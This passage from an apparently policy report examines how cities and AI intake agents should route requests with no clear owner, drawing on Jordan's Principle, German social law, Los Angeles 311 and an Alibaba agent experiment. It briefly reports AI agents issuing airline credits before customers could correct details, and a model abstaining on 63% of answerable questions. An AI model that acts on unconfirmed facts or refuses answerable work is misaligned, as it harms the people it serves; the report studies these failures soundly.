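Early commitment also caused trouble when the rules were complete. In the other parts of the study, the simulated customers behaved in 14 different ways. Agents passed 66% of tickets from plain, cooperative customers. When customers got a detail wrong and then corrected it, agents passed less than half that share, the worst result for any behaviour. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so some of the difference may come from harder tickets.

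Two tickets from a fictional airline give a cleaner comparison. Both began with the same message about a delayed flight. In one, only one of the two booked passengers had flown, but the customer first said both had and corrected the number later. All 144 attempts at this ticket failed. Agents issued a travel credit in 128 of the 141 attempts for which Devanathan and colleagues had transcripts, and in 123 of those the conversation ended before the customer could correct the number. The same builds passed the other ticket 49 times, and in each of those cases they failed the ticket with the correction, usually by issuing an identical credit in their first turn.

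This is another reason for an intake system to read the details back before it assigns a request. Reading them back would give someone time to look for a missing rule, though it wouldn't reveal the rule itself.

### Leaving the owner field empty

When no rule assigns an owner, the system should leave the owner field empty. The software has to allow this, because a form that won't save without a department forces the system to guess. *AgentGate* (2026), a design for routing requests among AI agents, includes the option of calling no agent when none is suitable. The Arctic test suggests that offering the option isn't enough, so the system also needs to check that a rule supports each assignment.

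To find out which rules a builder had kept, Devanathan and colleagues had a language model quote the relevant passage, and a program rejected any quotation that didn't appear word for word in the agent's files. A city could require the same check for every line that names an owner, with the passage quoted from the original mandate rather than the agent's notes. Opus 5.5 would have had to justify its audit-log line by quoting a list of incident contacts. The program would have accepted the quotation as genuine, but a human reviewer could have seen that it was about something else.

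The system should then tell the person that it has found no responsible department, who is looking for one, and when to expect news. If it names a likely department instead, the person may spend days chasing staff who never agreed to take the case. Whatever rule decides who holds a case until a department is found, the case should go to a named human and not to a shared mailbox that nobody in particular has to open.

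Finding an owner for one case doesn't close the gap for the next, so the system should also log the matter for someone with the authority to assign mandates, such as a city manager. A useful entry includes the person's original words, the name of whoever holds the case, and, for each department considered, the reason no rule assigns it the matter. The system should add later requests about the same matter to the existing entry, so that the log shows how often the gap matters. In New York, for example, a log would show how many other 311 callers had Audrey Tang's problem with the missing identity-card category.

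The software can suggest an owner, but it shouldn't assign one. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) found that the two collections of security policies it examined repeatedly left responsibility unclear. It cautions that finding such a gap doesn't settle how to fill it, because the answer may depend on laws, existing duties or a tolerance for risk that the documents don't show. The builders at Redwood Inference ignored the difference between finding a gap and deciding how to fill it when they settled a question the company had left open.

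After someone assigns the mandate, staff should replace the old record rather than add a new one beside it. In the airline part of *Context2Agent Bench*, agents that searched the raw documents, including old versions, scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had rewritten the documents into current notes, prompts or a linked set of facts.

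The log is for matters that nobody has made a decision about, so those a city has already decided not to handle, such as cooking odours in New York, don't belong in it.

### When "no owner" becomes a dumping ground

The obvious objection is that intake systems will answer "no owner" to every difficult request. Even fairly accurate software could do this, because requests with no owner are rare. The scores Rodrigues and Vas report imply that Claude Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope queries, or 3.5%, while RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 11.

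Suppose a city receives 1,000 requests and 20 of them have no owner. At Haiku's rates, the system would flag 17 of the 20 as having no owner, but it would also flag 34 requests that do have one, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. At RoBERTa's rates, it would flag 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag 2 others, but it would send the remaining 8 requests without an owner to departments that can't help.

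The system that flags more requests can still take less time overall. With the same 5-minute checks and 40-minute misroutings, the first system takes 51 × 5 + 3 × 40 = 375 minutes and the second takes 14 × 5 + 8 × 40 = 390. If unowned requests were much rarer, the second system would take less time. The city should therefore have someone check each flagged request before it enters the log. Otherwise, the official who assigns mandates will spend most of their time on requests that already have an owner.

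A model can also be far too cautious. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic questions whose right answer was on the list. Abstaining may have been sensible if the model couldn't identify the answer, but failing to identify a request's owner is different from finding that no rule assigns it one. An intake system should ask a question or refer the request to a reviewer in the first case, and record it in the log only in the second.

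Requiring agents to give a reason when they decline a question helps distinguish questions they can't handle from questions that belong to another agent. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in an assistant for merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify, where a coordinating model passes questions to specialised agents. They trained the specialised agents to decline a question only with an explanation and one of four reasons: the question is ambiguous, it lacks necessary information, it needs something the agent can't do, or it belongs to another agent. The coordinator can use the reason to decide whether to ask the merchant, try another agent or offer an alternative. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

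An agent that declined every question would have scored badly in that test, because 3,524 of the 4,000 questions were answerable. Most of the training questions were also answerable, so that the agents wouldn't learn to decline too often. The overall score combines correct answers with correct refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from declining. In a city, only the third reason resembles a missing mandate. For the others, the intake system would need to ask the resident a question, check the records or send the request to a different department.

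Lee guarded against overuse in another way, by limiting how many requests the router could wrongly keep and choosing the version that passed on the fewest within that limit. That version, which also asked users to confirm doubtful choices, wrongly kept 9 of the 150 requests it should have passed on, but still passed on at least 83 others needlessly. A city that sets such a limit should expect a similar trade-off and staff its reviews accordingly.

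Before launch, a city can measure both kinds of error with the method Wilcox and colleagues used. It can take past requests whose owners are certain, remove the relevant mandate from a copy of the records, and count how often the system still names a department. It can then restore the mandate and count how often the system wrongly reports that there is no owner. Repeating the test after every reorganisation would show whether either error has become more common.

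## Rules that make the first institution contacted act

A log of missing mandates helps the next person with the same problem, but someone still has to take charge of the current request while officials decide which institution is responsible for it. Under a first-contact rule, the institution that first received the request keeps it, and acts on it if necessary, until another institution accepts it. The institutions can settle any dispute over cost afterwards.

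These rules differ in how much they require of the first institution. Suppose a resident reports a sewer smell to the housing inspectors, who think it is the sewer department's job. A duty to forward requires the inspectors to pass the report on. A deadline rule gives them a fixed time to do so, and if they miss it, the case becomes theirs. A duty to act at once requires them to deal with the smell now and settle who pays later.

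### Duties to forward

The European Ombudsman's Code of Good Administrative Behaviour contains a typical duty to forward. Under Article 15, if a department of an EU institution receives a letter or complaint that it has no competence to deal with, it must transfer the file to the right service without delay, tell the sender, and give the name and telephone number of the official who now has it. The code isn't binding law, and the article covers only transfers within one institution.

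Giving the sender a name makes it harder for a file to get lost, but a plain duty to forward doesn't stop the recipient from forwarding it again. If the sewer department thinks the smell comes from the building's own pipes, it can send the report back to the inspectors, and both departments will have complied. The duty also doesn't help with a request that no department is responsible for, because there is no right place to send it.

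### Germany's two-week deadline

Germany has a stronger rule for people with disabilities, who may need help from any of several public bodies, including health insurers, pension insurers and the employment agency. Section 14 of Book IX of the Social Code, in the version in force since 2018, covers applications made to the wrong body. For example, an employee might ask a health insurer for a hearing aid that the pension insurer may have to fund because the employee needs it for work.

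The health insurer has two weeks from receiving the application to check whether it is responsible. If it isn't responsible for any of the request, it must forward the application without delay to the body it considers responsible, and tell the applicant. If it doesn't forward the application, it must assess the applicant's needs in full and provide the benefits, including those that another body would normally provide. It must decide within three weeks of receiving the application unless it needs an expert report.

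If the health insurer does forward the application, the pension insurer can't send it back. It has its own three weeks to decide, and it must decide even if it thinks the health insurer was responsible. It may pass the application to a third body only if that body agrees, and the deadline keeps running.

Section 14 also covers cases where responsibility depends on a fact that nobody can establish in time. If the cause of a disability determines who pays and is still unclear after two weeks, the application should go to the body that pays regardless of cause. New York similarly requires one department to inspect every sewer backup.

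Under section 16, a body that had to decide an application because another body forwarded it can recover its costs from the body that was responsible, but a body that kept an application it should have forwarded generally can't. This gives each body a financial reason to check incoming applications. The rule also means a busy office may be tempted to forward doubtful cases without much thought, but this can happen to an applicant only once, because the next body must decide the application.

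The applicant is entitled to a decision but not necessarily to a benefit. If no law grants the hearing aid, the deciding body refuses and the applicant can challenge the refusal, which is much better than waiting indefinitely. Cities can copy this only in part, because the German bodies form a fixed list and can all pay for the services in question. A parks department that misses a deadline can't repair a sewer, but it can take on the job of finding someone who will and reporting back to the resident. Two weeks is far too long for an emergency.

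### Jordan's Principle

Jordan's Principle in Canada is a duty to act at once. It is named after Jordan River Anderson, a boy from Norway House Cree Nation in Manitoba who had a rare neuromuscular disease. According to the Jordan's Principle Working Group's *Without denial, delay, or disruption* (2015), his community could not treat his complex needs, so he lived in a hospital in Winnipeg, far from home. In 2001, a hospital team decided that a specialised foster home nearer his community would suit him best.

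Provinces fund and deliver health and social services for most Canadian children, but the federal government generally funds them for First Nations children on reserves. The federal and Manitoba governments disagreed about who should pay for Jordan's care at home, even over items as small as a showerhead. He stayed in hospital for more than two years with no medical need to be there. He died there in 2005, aged five, having never lived in a family home.

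The problem in Jordan's case was that neither government had to do anything until the two agreed. Both knew what he needed, and better routing wouldn't have helped him. Under the rule that First Nations advocates proposed in his name, the government or department contacted first pays without delay and can take the dispute to a settlement process afterwards.

In December 2007, the House of Commons unanimously passed a motion that the government should "immediately adopt a child-first principle, based on Jordan's Principle". The motion set no deadline and didn't say who had to pay first. The government then applied the principle very narrowly. *Implications of Jordan's Principle for Canadian Allied Health Professionals* (Boudreau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) explains that a child had to live on a reserve, have a complex combination of health conditions, and face a clear dispute between governments.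 Indigenous Services Canada's *Timeline* acknowledges that the federal response identified no cases because its scope was so narrow. Requiring proof of a dispute defeats the purpose of a first-contact rule, because officials can then argue about whether a dispute exists.

The Assembly of First Nations and the First Nations Child and Family Caring Society, an advocacy organisation, had filed a human rights complaint in February 2007. In 2016, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal ruled that Canada was discriminating against First Nations children and ordered it to apply the principle in full. According to Indigenous Services Canada, further orders in 2016 and 2017 extended the principle to all First Nations children, on and off reserve, and removed the need for a dispute. The department of first contact now had to pay without first holding case conferences with other officials. For a request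 involving one child, it had to decide within 12 hours if the request was urgent and 48 hours otherwise. For group requests, the limits were 48 hours and one week respectively.

### The backlog

Indigenous Services Canada couldn't keep up with the requests it received. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *2025 CHRT 6* (January 29, 2025) gives an estimate of between 40,000 and 82,000 backlogged requests as of March 27, 2024. On December 4, 2024, government lawyers put the backlog at about 131,000, including about 25,000 that requesters had marked urgent. In the first nine months of fiscal 2023–24, the department decided an average of 386 requests a day. At that pace, clearing 131,000 would take almost a year even if no new requests arrived.

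The ruling also gives figures for two quarters that show how the service changed.

| | April–June 2022 | October–December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 21,918 | 34,877 |
| Share marked urgent | 2% | 26% |
| Share decided on time | 41% | 29% |

By these figures, on-time decisions rose slightly, from about 9,000 to 10,100, while late ones nearly doubled, from about 12,900 to 24,800. The department was missing its deadlines of 12 to 48 hours in most cases, although Boudreau and colleagues write that most applications take about that long.

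Canada explained that demand had surged because more families knew about the principle and because the pandemic, living costs and wildfires had added to their needs. It put much of the blame on "Back-to-Basics", a policy it had developed with the Caring Society and adopted in early 2022. The policy required very little paperwork and obliged intake officers to accept a requester's own statement that a request was urgent. Canada also said it could not redirect people to existing programmes, so its queue included requests that those programmes could have met.

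The Caring Society put more weight on how the department ran its intake. It told the tribunal that callers waited a long time for callbacks and that many thousands of emailed requests sat unopened. It asked for more staff with the authority to decide urgent cases. According to one email in evidence, an office in British Columbia had 1,000 applications in its queue in July 2023 and more than 2,000 unopened in its inbox, a backlog caused by short staffing and the rise in applications.

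The tribunal agreed with Canada that Back-to-Basics was a significant cause. But it also found it understandable that families turned to Jordan's Principle, because the tribunal had earlier found gaps in the other federal programmes and ordered Canada to close them. One of these programmes had required advance approval for emergency dental care.

The figures support both accounts. The department grew from 65 full-time staff in fiscal 2018–19 to about 476 five years later, and each employee was deciding roughly a fifth more requests a year, so the staff weren't slowing down. But self-declared urgency can't be the whole explanation, because in spring 2022, when people had marked only 2% of requests urgent, the department was already late on 59% of them.

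### Who decides what is urgent

Under Back-to-Basics, intake officers couldn't lower a request's priority, whatever it was for. The requests marked urgent included movie passes, modelling headshots and a lawnmower. Canada argued that it had to take urgent requests in the order they arrived, because it couldn't both sort them and decide them within 12 hours. This is the over-triage problem described earlier.

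The Caring Society warned against judging a request by the type of item. Its executive director, Cindy Blackstock, described a child with cystic fibrosis whose doctor had recommended a generator and a fridge because her medication needed reliable cold storage. The department refused, and the child died without getting approval. A language model that saw only "fridge" would probably make the same mistake. An intake system should ask what the item is for, or check the doctor's letter, before lowering the request's priority.

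The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal took a middle course. It said that a person's own claim of urgency needs the support of a health worker or other qualified professional, and that staff must be able to reclassify requests. But until the parties agreed on who counts as a qualified professional, the department had to treat a request as urgent if a qualified professional had called it urgent. The tribunal ordered Canada to triage the whole backlog and to contact everyone with an undecided urgent case within 14 days to prevent irreparable harm. It refused to extend the 12-hour limit to 48 hours. Canada also wanted to replace the fixed limits for non-urgent requests with "without unreasonable delay", but the tribunal rejected that wording as too vague.

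Reclassification probably can't shorten the queue much. When Canada reviewed 31,258 requests marked urgent in 2022 and 2023, it judged 5,800, fewer than one in five, to be likely misclassified. If the same share applied to the 25,000 requests in the backlog, more than 20,000 would still be urgent. Canada's reviewers may have missed some misclassified requests, and the share could have risen by late 2024, but Canada had the most reason to find them.

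The tribunal also let the department refer people to First Nations organisations that already administer similar support under agreements with Canada. For urgent requests, the department must first consider whether a referral would get help to the child faster. A child without food should get food first and a referral afterwards. These conditions are a good model for any first-contact rule because they allow referrals without letting them delay urgent help.

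### Since the ruling

In February 2025, the government introduced stricter rules on what the principle covers and what documents people must provide. Indigenous Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a January 2026 briefing for the minister, says the department approved 39,428 requests between April and November 2025, 55% fewer than in the same months of 2024. It attributes the fall to the new rules, the remaining backlog, and a policy of making sure people spend earlier funding before they receive more. It describes the backlog as "decreasing slightly" but gives no number, so the latest firm figure is still 131,000, from December 2024.

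The change was especially sharp for education support in Ontario. Approvals there fell from 2,608 in six months of 2024 to 66 in a similar period of 2025, and funding fell from $122 million to $1.2 million (Kassar and Friesen, 2026, *Does Jordan's Principle need reform, or just reliable funding?*).

After such a change, the queue can shrink because people stop applying or staff refuse more requests, even if children aren't getting help sooner. The Caring Society's *Honouring Jordan’s Principle* (2026) calls for public reports on whether children received timely support, not just on how many files the department closed. It says that children still wait months or years, and that staff may reclassify requests as non-urgent despite serious foreseeable harm. It also objects that families again have to show that no other programme will help. If so, Canada has brought back part of the requirement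 that made the early version useless.

Mediation and further talks ended in 2025 without resolving the dispute. In an August 2026 letter, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal (2026) scheduled a hearing for October and told Canada that it couldn't simply assert that the tribunal should stay out of managing the backlog. Four First Nations organisations then asked for 39 new orders. On September 22, according to the Caring Society (2026), Canada asked the tribunal to dismiss them all, arguing that they exceeded the tribunal's role, duplicated existing work and could slow progress on the backlog. The proceedings were still under way in November (Caring Society, *What is happening at the Tribunal regarding Jordan's Principle*, 2026).

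### The argument for the rule

The case for a first-contact rule rests on four premises:

1. Somebody has to look after a request while its owner is uncertain.
2. The institution that received it is the easiest one to identify, because there is a record of who got it and when.
3. Waiting can do the person lasting harm, whereas institutions can reimburse each other later.
4. The institution that received the request can do something useful about it.

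If all four conditions hold, the receiving institution should keep the request, and it should act before the dispute is resolved if waiting would do serious harm. The rule applies whether or not this institution is the most likely owner, so the person can get help before the institutions agree on who is responsible.

One objection is that costs shift to whichever institution is easiest to reach. If nobody reimburses that institution, the others save money by being slow and hard to contact. Canada told the tribunal that it doesn't recover money from the provinces for Jordan's Principle services. The tribunal suspected that this made provinces more willing to send families to the federal programme, though neither side had argued the point and the tribunal made no finding on it. Jordan's Principle was supposed to combine paying first with settling the bill afterwards, but the settling doesn't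 seem to be happening. A city that adopts such a rule should set up the reimbursement process at the same time, with a standard charge for common cases so that departments don't spend more on arguing than the service cost.

Another objection is that the first institution may not be competent to act. This objection is strong if housing inspectors would have to repair a sewer themselves, but weak if they could lawfully pay a contractor to do it. Jordan's case was easier in this respect because the hospital team had already decided what he needed and the governments only had to fund it. Judging what someone needs is harder. In fiscal 2022–23, the Jordan's Principle appeals process overturned 59% of the 1,258 decisions it reviewed. People presumably appeal the decisions that look weakest, so the error rate for all refusals was probably lower, but the figure is high enough that officials should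 probably rely heavily on a qualified professional's recommendation. Where an institution can't lawfully or safely do the work, it should have to remove any immediate danger it can, find someone who can help, and keep the case until they take it.

The objection best supported by the Canadian evidence is that these rules make queues grow. A rule that accepts everyone attracts more requests, and a legal deadline doesn't provide the staff to meet it. A senior official testified that the department would probably need at least twice as many staff to meet the existing deadlines, although the tribunal found too little evidence for that estimate. But the queue also makes previously hidden need visible. When the government recognised no Jordan's Principle cases, it had no backlog, even though children were going without services.

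The backlog is therefore a reason to base the institution's duty on how much harm a delay could cause. For most requests to a city, it is enough to require the department to forward the request by a short deadline and to keep the case if it misses that deadline. A duty to act at once should apply where delay could cause serious harm, and the institution needs staff and money set aside to fulfil it. If that duty also covers requests for lawnmowers, it becomes harder for the institution to act at once for a child who needs a fridge for her medicine.

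### When the first contact is software

An AI agent can receive a request, but it has no mandate or budget, and a tribunal can't order it to act. The first institution contacted is therefore the one that deployed the agent. If a resident reports a problem to a city's 311 assistant, the city has received the request at that moment, even if a private company runs the software and the assistant has not yet chosen a department. The city should name a team that holds every request until a department accepts it. Otherwise, the 311 office and the departments can each say the request never reached them.

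The institution also has to decide when the clock starts. In the Jordan's Principle case, the Caring Society wanted it to start when a family first tries to make a request. The Canadian Human Rights Commission, which took part in the case, suggested starting it when a supporting letter from a professional or an Elder arrives. A senior official testified, with some hesitation, that the department started it only after staff had entered the complete file into its case system, so the time a request sat unopened in an inbox didn't count. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal made no finding about the department's actual practice. It said that in its orders it had intended the clock to start on receipt, except where officials reasonably needed more clinical information, and it told the parties to work out guidelines.

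Suppose a family emails a request on March 1, a doctor's letter arrives on March 22, staff complete the file on March 25, and the department decides on March 27. The family has waited 26 days, but the department can accurately report that it decided in five days, counting from the letter, or in two, counting from the completed file. The two-day count meets the 48-hour limit.

An AI intake system can make this problem worse if the deadline starts running only when the agent opens a ticket. The system should instead count from the first message that describes a need, which it should save before asking any questions. It can pause the deadline while it waits for a necessary fact, but it should log the reason and keep counting the total wait. Forwarding the request shouldn't reset that count. Canada's Access to Information Act sensibly runs the time limit from the day the first federal institution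 received a request, even if that institution transfers it to another.

Software could also have prevented part of the Canadian backlog. A language model can read an email within seconds of its arrival and alert staff to anything that looks urgent. Staff should check the rest too because the model will make triage errors, but even with those errors, this is much safer than leaving requests unread for weeks. People also need a quick way to report that a waiting request has become urgent, which the tribunal ordered Canada to provide.

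Reading the request quickly achieves little if nobody can act on it. Call-centre agents for Jordan's Principle take requests but can't decide them, so the department keeps an official on call overnight who can. An AI intake system with a duty to act at once also needs a person on duty at all hours with the authority to spend money or send help.

Automated forwarding also needs a limit, because two AI agents can return a request to each other many times in a minute while each follows its instructions correctly. The German rule suggests that an agent may forward a request only once, and that a receiving department that disagrees must handle the request itself or find another department that agrees to take it. In cities, the receiving department may have no power to do the work, so a human with authority over both departments should decide instead. The team that first held the request should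 keep it until then.

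## What makes a handoff complete

A team that is holding a request needs to know when it can let go. A handoff, the transfer of a request from one handler to another, is complete when it meets five conditions:

1. A named receiver: the request goes to a particular person, or to a team with a named person on duty.
2. Acceptance: the receiver has agreed to take it.
3. The case history: the receiver gets the person's own words, the facts collected so far, and a record of what earlier handlers tried or promised.
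4. A deadline: the receiver has a set time to accept or refuse, and another to act.
5. A way back: if the receiver refuses or doesn't answer, the request returns to someone who has to deal with it.

Suppose a city's 311 team sends a report of a sewer smell to a sewer department supervisor at 9:00 and asks for an answer by 9:30. At 9:20, the supervisor sees that the smell is indoors and declines the case. The report goes back to the 311 team, which can now rule out one department. If the team didn't wait for acceptance, it would have closed its side of the case at 9:00. If the report couldn't be returned to the team, the refusal would have ended the matter without the resident knowing.

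A department can agree in advance to take all pothole reports, as long as a named person watches the queue and can return any sent there by mistake. Accepting each report separately would waste time. Case-by-case acceptance matters most for requests that fall between mandates, because departments are most likely to refuse those.

### Phone numbers, unread tickets and closed offices

Giving someone a phone number meets none of the five conditions. The person has to make the call and explain the problem again, and if they never call, nobody notices. A phone number is still the right answer when the institution doesn't handle the matter, but the system should record it as a refusal.

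Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe software that can check for this automatically. It turns a written policy into a program that sends a few narrow questions to a cheap language model and combines the answers in ordinary code. Under one of their test policies, a customer service agent has escalated a conversation if its final reply connects the user with a human. A program generated from that policy specifies that a reply counts if it transfers the user to a live person, opens a ticket that a human specialist will handle, says that a human will make contact, or links to a live chat with a human. A phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page doesn't count.

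It can be hard to tell whether a reply counts as an escalation. In one sample conversation, a customer wants a refund for a blender that never arrived. The agent finally replies that it has logged the report and that "we" will review the delivery records within 3 to 5 business days. Mazza and Levi don't treat this as an escalation, presumably because the agent never promises that a person will take the case.

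Programs running on Gemini 3.5 Flash were 95% accurate at judging whether the agent had handled escalation properly in 286 test conversations. The same model was 69% accurate when given the whole policy in a single prompt. These figures also cover a separate judgement, whether the user had raised the same problem at least three times, so they don't show how accurate the phone-number test is on its own. Still, a city could run a similar check on its transcripts to find out how many of its "escalations" only gave the user a phone number.

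The check covers only the agent's last reply, so it can confirm that a promise was made but not that anyone kept it. An agent would pass the check by opening a ticket for a specialist who never reads it. The ticket may contain a full case history, a team's name and a target date even though no one has accepted the case. The target date helps only if the software alerts the sending team when the date is missed.

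A call transferred to a closed office is harder to spot, because a phone system may log the transfer as successful when a recording answers. A link to a live chat can fail in the same way after hours. The intake system needs each office's opening hours, and it should stay on the line until a person picks up. If nobody does, it should take the caller back, or arrange a callback and send the notes to whoever will make it.

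### Acceptance before reassignment

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way for software to record work that passes between people and AI agents. One participant proposes a handoff that includes a summary of each task, its status, the next action, anything blocking it and any policy limits that apply. After the receiver accepts, the coordinating software reassigns the tasks. The software logs each step without changing earlier entries.

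In one scenario, a support manager in Europe takes over from a colleague in the Asia-Pacific region at 3 a.m. Without the protocol, the manager spends 20 minutes piecing together the night's events from a 200-message chat thread and two other systems. With it, the colleague leaves a note about three tickets. One is waiting for the customer and another is with the legal team. For the third, an AI agent has drafted a reply that quotes the previous day's shipping policy, and the colleague warns the next shift not to approve it. Someone who received only the draft could easily have sent it, so a case history should include the AI's known mistakes.

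The scenario leaves two of the five conditions partly unmet. The colleague addresses the handoff to the whole European shift, so each member could assume that someone else has taken it. The proposal also sets no deadline for a reply. CHAP already lets an agent ask staff a question with a deadline and a default answer if nobody replies. A city could treat handoffs the same way and make "return to sender" the default.

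Shahid and colleagues also require software to distinguish deliberate abstention from silence, a timeout or a failure. A handoff needs the same distinction because the sender should look for another owner after a refusal, but after silence should first find out whether anyone saw the request.

An acceptance in the log doesn't prove that the receiver read the case, and Shahid and colleagues say their protocol can't prevent people from approving things unread. They list empirical evaluation as future work, so there is no evidence yet that the accept step reduces lost requests. A permanent log also creates a privacy risk, since residents may mention an illness or a family dispute in their requests. Shahid and colleagues sensibly recommend keeping sensitive material in a separate, access-controlled store and putting only a reference to it in the log.

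### Calls that Los Angeles didn't need to transfer

Some handoffs would be unnecessary if the request went to the right place first. *The 411 on 311* (2021), a report by the Los Angeles City Controller, found that the city's 311 agents transferred more than 40% of the calls they answered, compared with 5% to 20% in similar cities. A major cause was that the city sent all public calls for the Department of Building and Safety to 311 first, although only the department's staff could answer technical questions. As a result, 311 agents transferred more than 70% of calls about zoning, building codes and permits. They also had to transfer complaints about substandard rental housing, because the responsible department had not connected its service to the 311 system.

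Callers waited an average of 3.3 minutes for 311 in 2019 and could then wait again after a transfer. The controller recommended either training 311 agents to handle the most frequently transferred calls or sending those calls directly to the right department, for example through the phone menu. Redirecting the five most common types could have cut 311's call volume by 21%. An AI system could do much of this routing by recognising, for example, a permit question from the caller's first sentence.

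The way the city funded 311 may have helped keep the arrangement in place, because part of the funding depended on how many calls 311 answered for other departments, including calls it only transferred. The controller argued that the city shouldn't pay 311 to screen calls when the screening adds nothing.

The audit also shows why software alone can't ensure that a handoff has a deadline. The 311 service had signed agreements with most departments, but not with the two bureaus that handled 72% of the requests submitted through 311, and the agreements it had set no time limits for service requests. The controller wrote that 311 lacked the authority to overcome departments' reluctance and needed support from city policymakers. The audit is more than five years old. It reports how often callers were transferred but not how many got help afterwards.

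### The Alibaba experiment

A handoff can meet all five conditions and still come too late. The best evidence is the August 2024 experiment on Alibaba's platform Taobao, described earlier, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI agent alongside their other chats and 345 to work without it. The data also cover the two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent.

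From the start, each of the agent's chats had a designated worker who could watch it and remained responsible for completing it. That worker was the receiver for any handoff, so no department had to agree to take the case.

Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in customer ratings or in how often customers contacted the platform again about the same problem within seven days. The overall effect was small partly because only 5.8% of chats were of a type the agent could handle. For those chats, duration fell by about 15% and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the increase was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, so the agent may have left more problems unresolved.

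The agent had an unexpected benefit for chats it couldn't handle. Workers who had the agent switched away from those chats less often, finished them slightly faster, and received ratings 0.09 points higher. This is a reason not to judge an AI system only by the requests it handles itself.

Wang and colleagues then divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and how a human took over. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

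| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a problem beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated because the customer was frustrated | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No human took over | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

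The percentages for duration differ from those in the paper. For frustrated customers, for example, the paper gives 40.8% instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes.

Customers gave low ratings even when the agent finished the chat alone and they were no more likely to make contact again. A low rating may therefore reflect how the agent communicates rather than a failure to solve the problem. Repeat contacts are a better measure of whether a handoff worked, and only handoffs of frustrated customers clearly led to more of them.

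### Why late takeovers fail

Judging from the figures, frustrated customers had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before a human worker took over, compared with about three when the problem was technical. The worker therefore had to solve the original problem and deal with the customer's anger at the failed attempts.

The drop in workers' effort was fairly small. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical cases, and their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers make less effort when they think a conversation is past saving. That is plausible, but a difference of about one message probably explains only part of the damage. The pay scheme may have made it easier to give up, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats the agent couldn't handle but apparently not on those it could. But the scheme applied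 to all three kinds of takeover, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself.

The comparison is also weaker because Alibaba randomly assigned which workers had the agent, but not the timing or type of takeover. The software selected customers who were already frustrated, while the matched customers were similar in other ways but not necessarily frustrated. Some of the frustrated customers would probably have given low ratings even if a human had helped them from the beginning. Workers may also have chosen to take over the chats they thought they could save. The experiment is therefore good evidence about introducing the agent, but weaker evidence that taking over the same chats earlier would have fixed them.

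The Taobao study also can't test the hardest part of a public handoff. Taobao's workers all served the same company, so none could reply that the problem belonged to another department. Public services often need that other department's cooperation, and residents can't switch to another sewer department the way shoppers can switch companies. Public problems may also take months to resolve, so a seven-day count of repeat contacts could miss a housing repair that never happened or count a resident who has given up as a success.

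### Should people always be able to demand a human?

Callers who choose Rivy, the AI assistant on Riverside's 311 line, can switch to a person at any time. TechSpot calculates that Rivy took about 6.5% of the reported calls and operators took the rest. About a quarter of Rivy's calls also went to an operator, so about 95% of all calls reached a person.

These figures are an imperfect measure of what callers prefer because the menu offers the human first, some callers may not know what Rivy can do, and TechSpot doesn't say what period the figures cover. But they fit a 2024 Gartner survey cited in the same article, in which 64% of 5,728 people said they would rather companies kept AI out of customer service. The local Raincross Gazette's *Riverside introduces new AI assistant to website* describes the website version of Rivy as helpful for quick, simple questions but "not ready to replace a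 real person" when someone has a real problem. The reviewer wanted more links or suggestions for solving particular problems.

The main reason to guarantee access to a human is that callers often notice a mistake before the software detects it. A caller can tell at once that an AI agent has misunderstood the address, while the agent may continue with high confidence. Asking for a human lets the caller correct an error that the automatic checks have missed. This guarantee is especially important in public services, where the caller has nowhere else to go.

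The main argument against it is cost. Suppose Riverside sent every caller to Rivy first and still only a quarter moved on to a person. Operators would take about 34,000 of the reported calls instead of 131,000. At $17.19 a call, the help-desk average that Gupta cites, that would save about $1.7 million. The real saving would probably be much smaller, because the people who choose Rivy now are likely to have the simplest questions and a 311 call may cost less than an IT call. But even a tenth of that saving would be more than three times the roughly $50,000 a year that Rivy costs.

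Someone who insists on asking an operator about opening hours also makes callers with complicated problems wait longer. As in the earlier queueing example, waits grow steeply when staff are already busy.

These are good reasons to let AI answer first, but much weaker reasons to stop people from switching to a human. A city that lets callers switch still saves money on every question the AI answers to their satisfaction. Preventing the switch saves money only on people who wanted a human and couldn't reach one, and some of them will call again or go without help.

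People should therefore always be able to demand a human, without giving a reason or proving that the AI has failed. Under the policy that Mazza and Levi tested, escalation is warranted once a user has raised the same unresolved problem three times. That may be a reasonable threshold when the user hasn't asked for a person, but applying it to someone who has would risk the kind of late takeover that went badly at Alibaba.

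People should have a right to a complete handoff, though not necessarily to an immediate conversation. If every operator is busy, the AI can save the request, take a phone number and give a time for the callback. Staff should return calls in order of urgency, so that asking for a human doesn't put a routine question ahead of an emergency. Whoever calls back needs the authority to change a routing decision or contact the responsible department, because an employee who can only read out the AI's answer adds little. A city should budget staff time for callbacks before promising them.

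## Requests that disappear without a decision

A request is silently dropped when it ends with no result and nobody tells the person who made it, as when staff promise a callback and never make it. A refusal is different because the person gets an answer and can challenge it or look elsewhere. A delayed request isn't a silent drop because somebody is still responsible for it. A misrouted request becomes one only if the wrong department closes or forgets it without telling anyone. A message that wrongly says the work is done doesn't count as telling the person.

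### Where requests get lost

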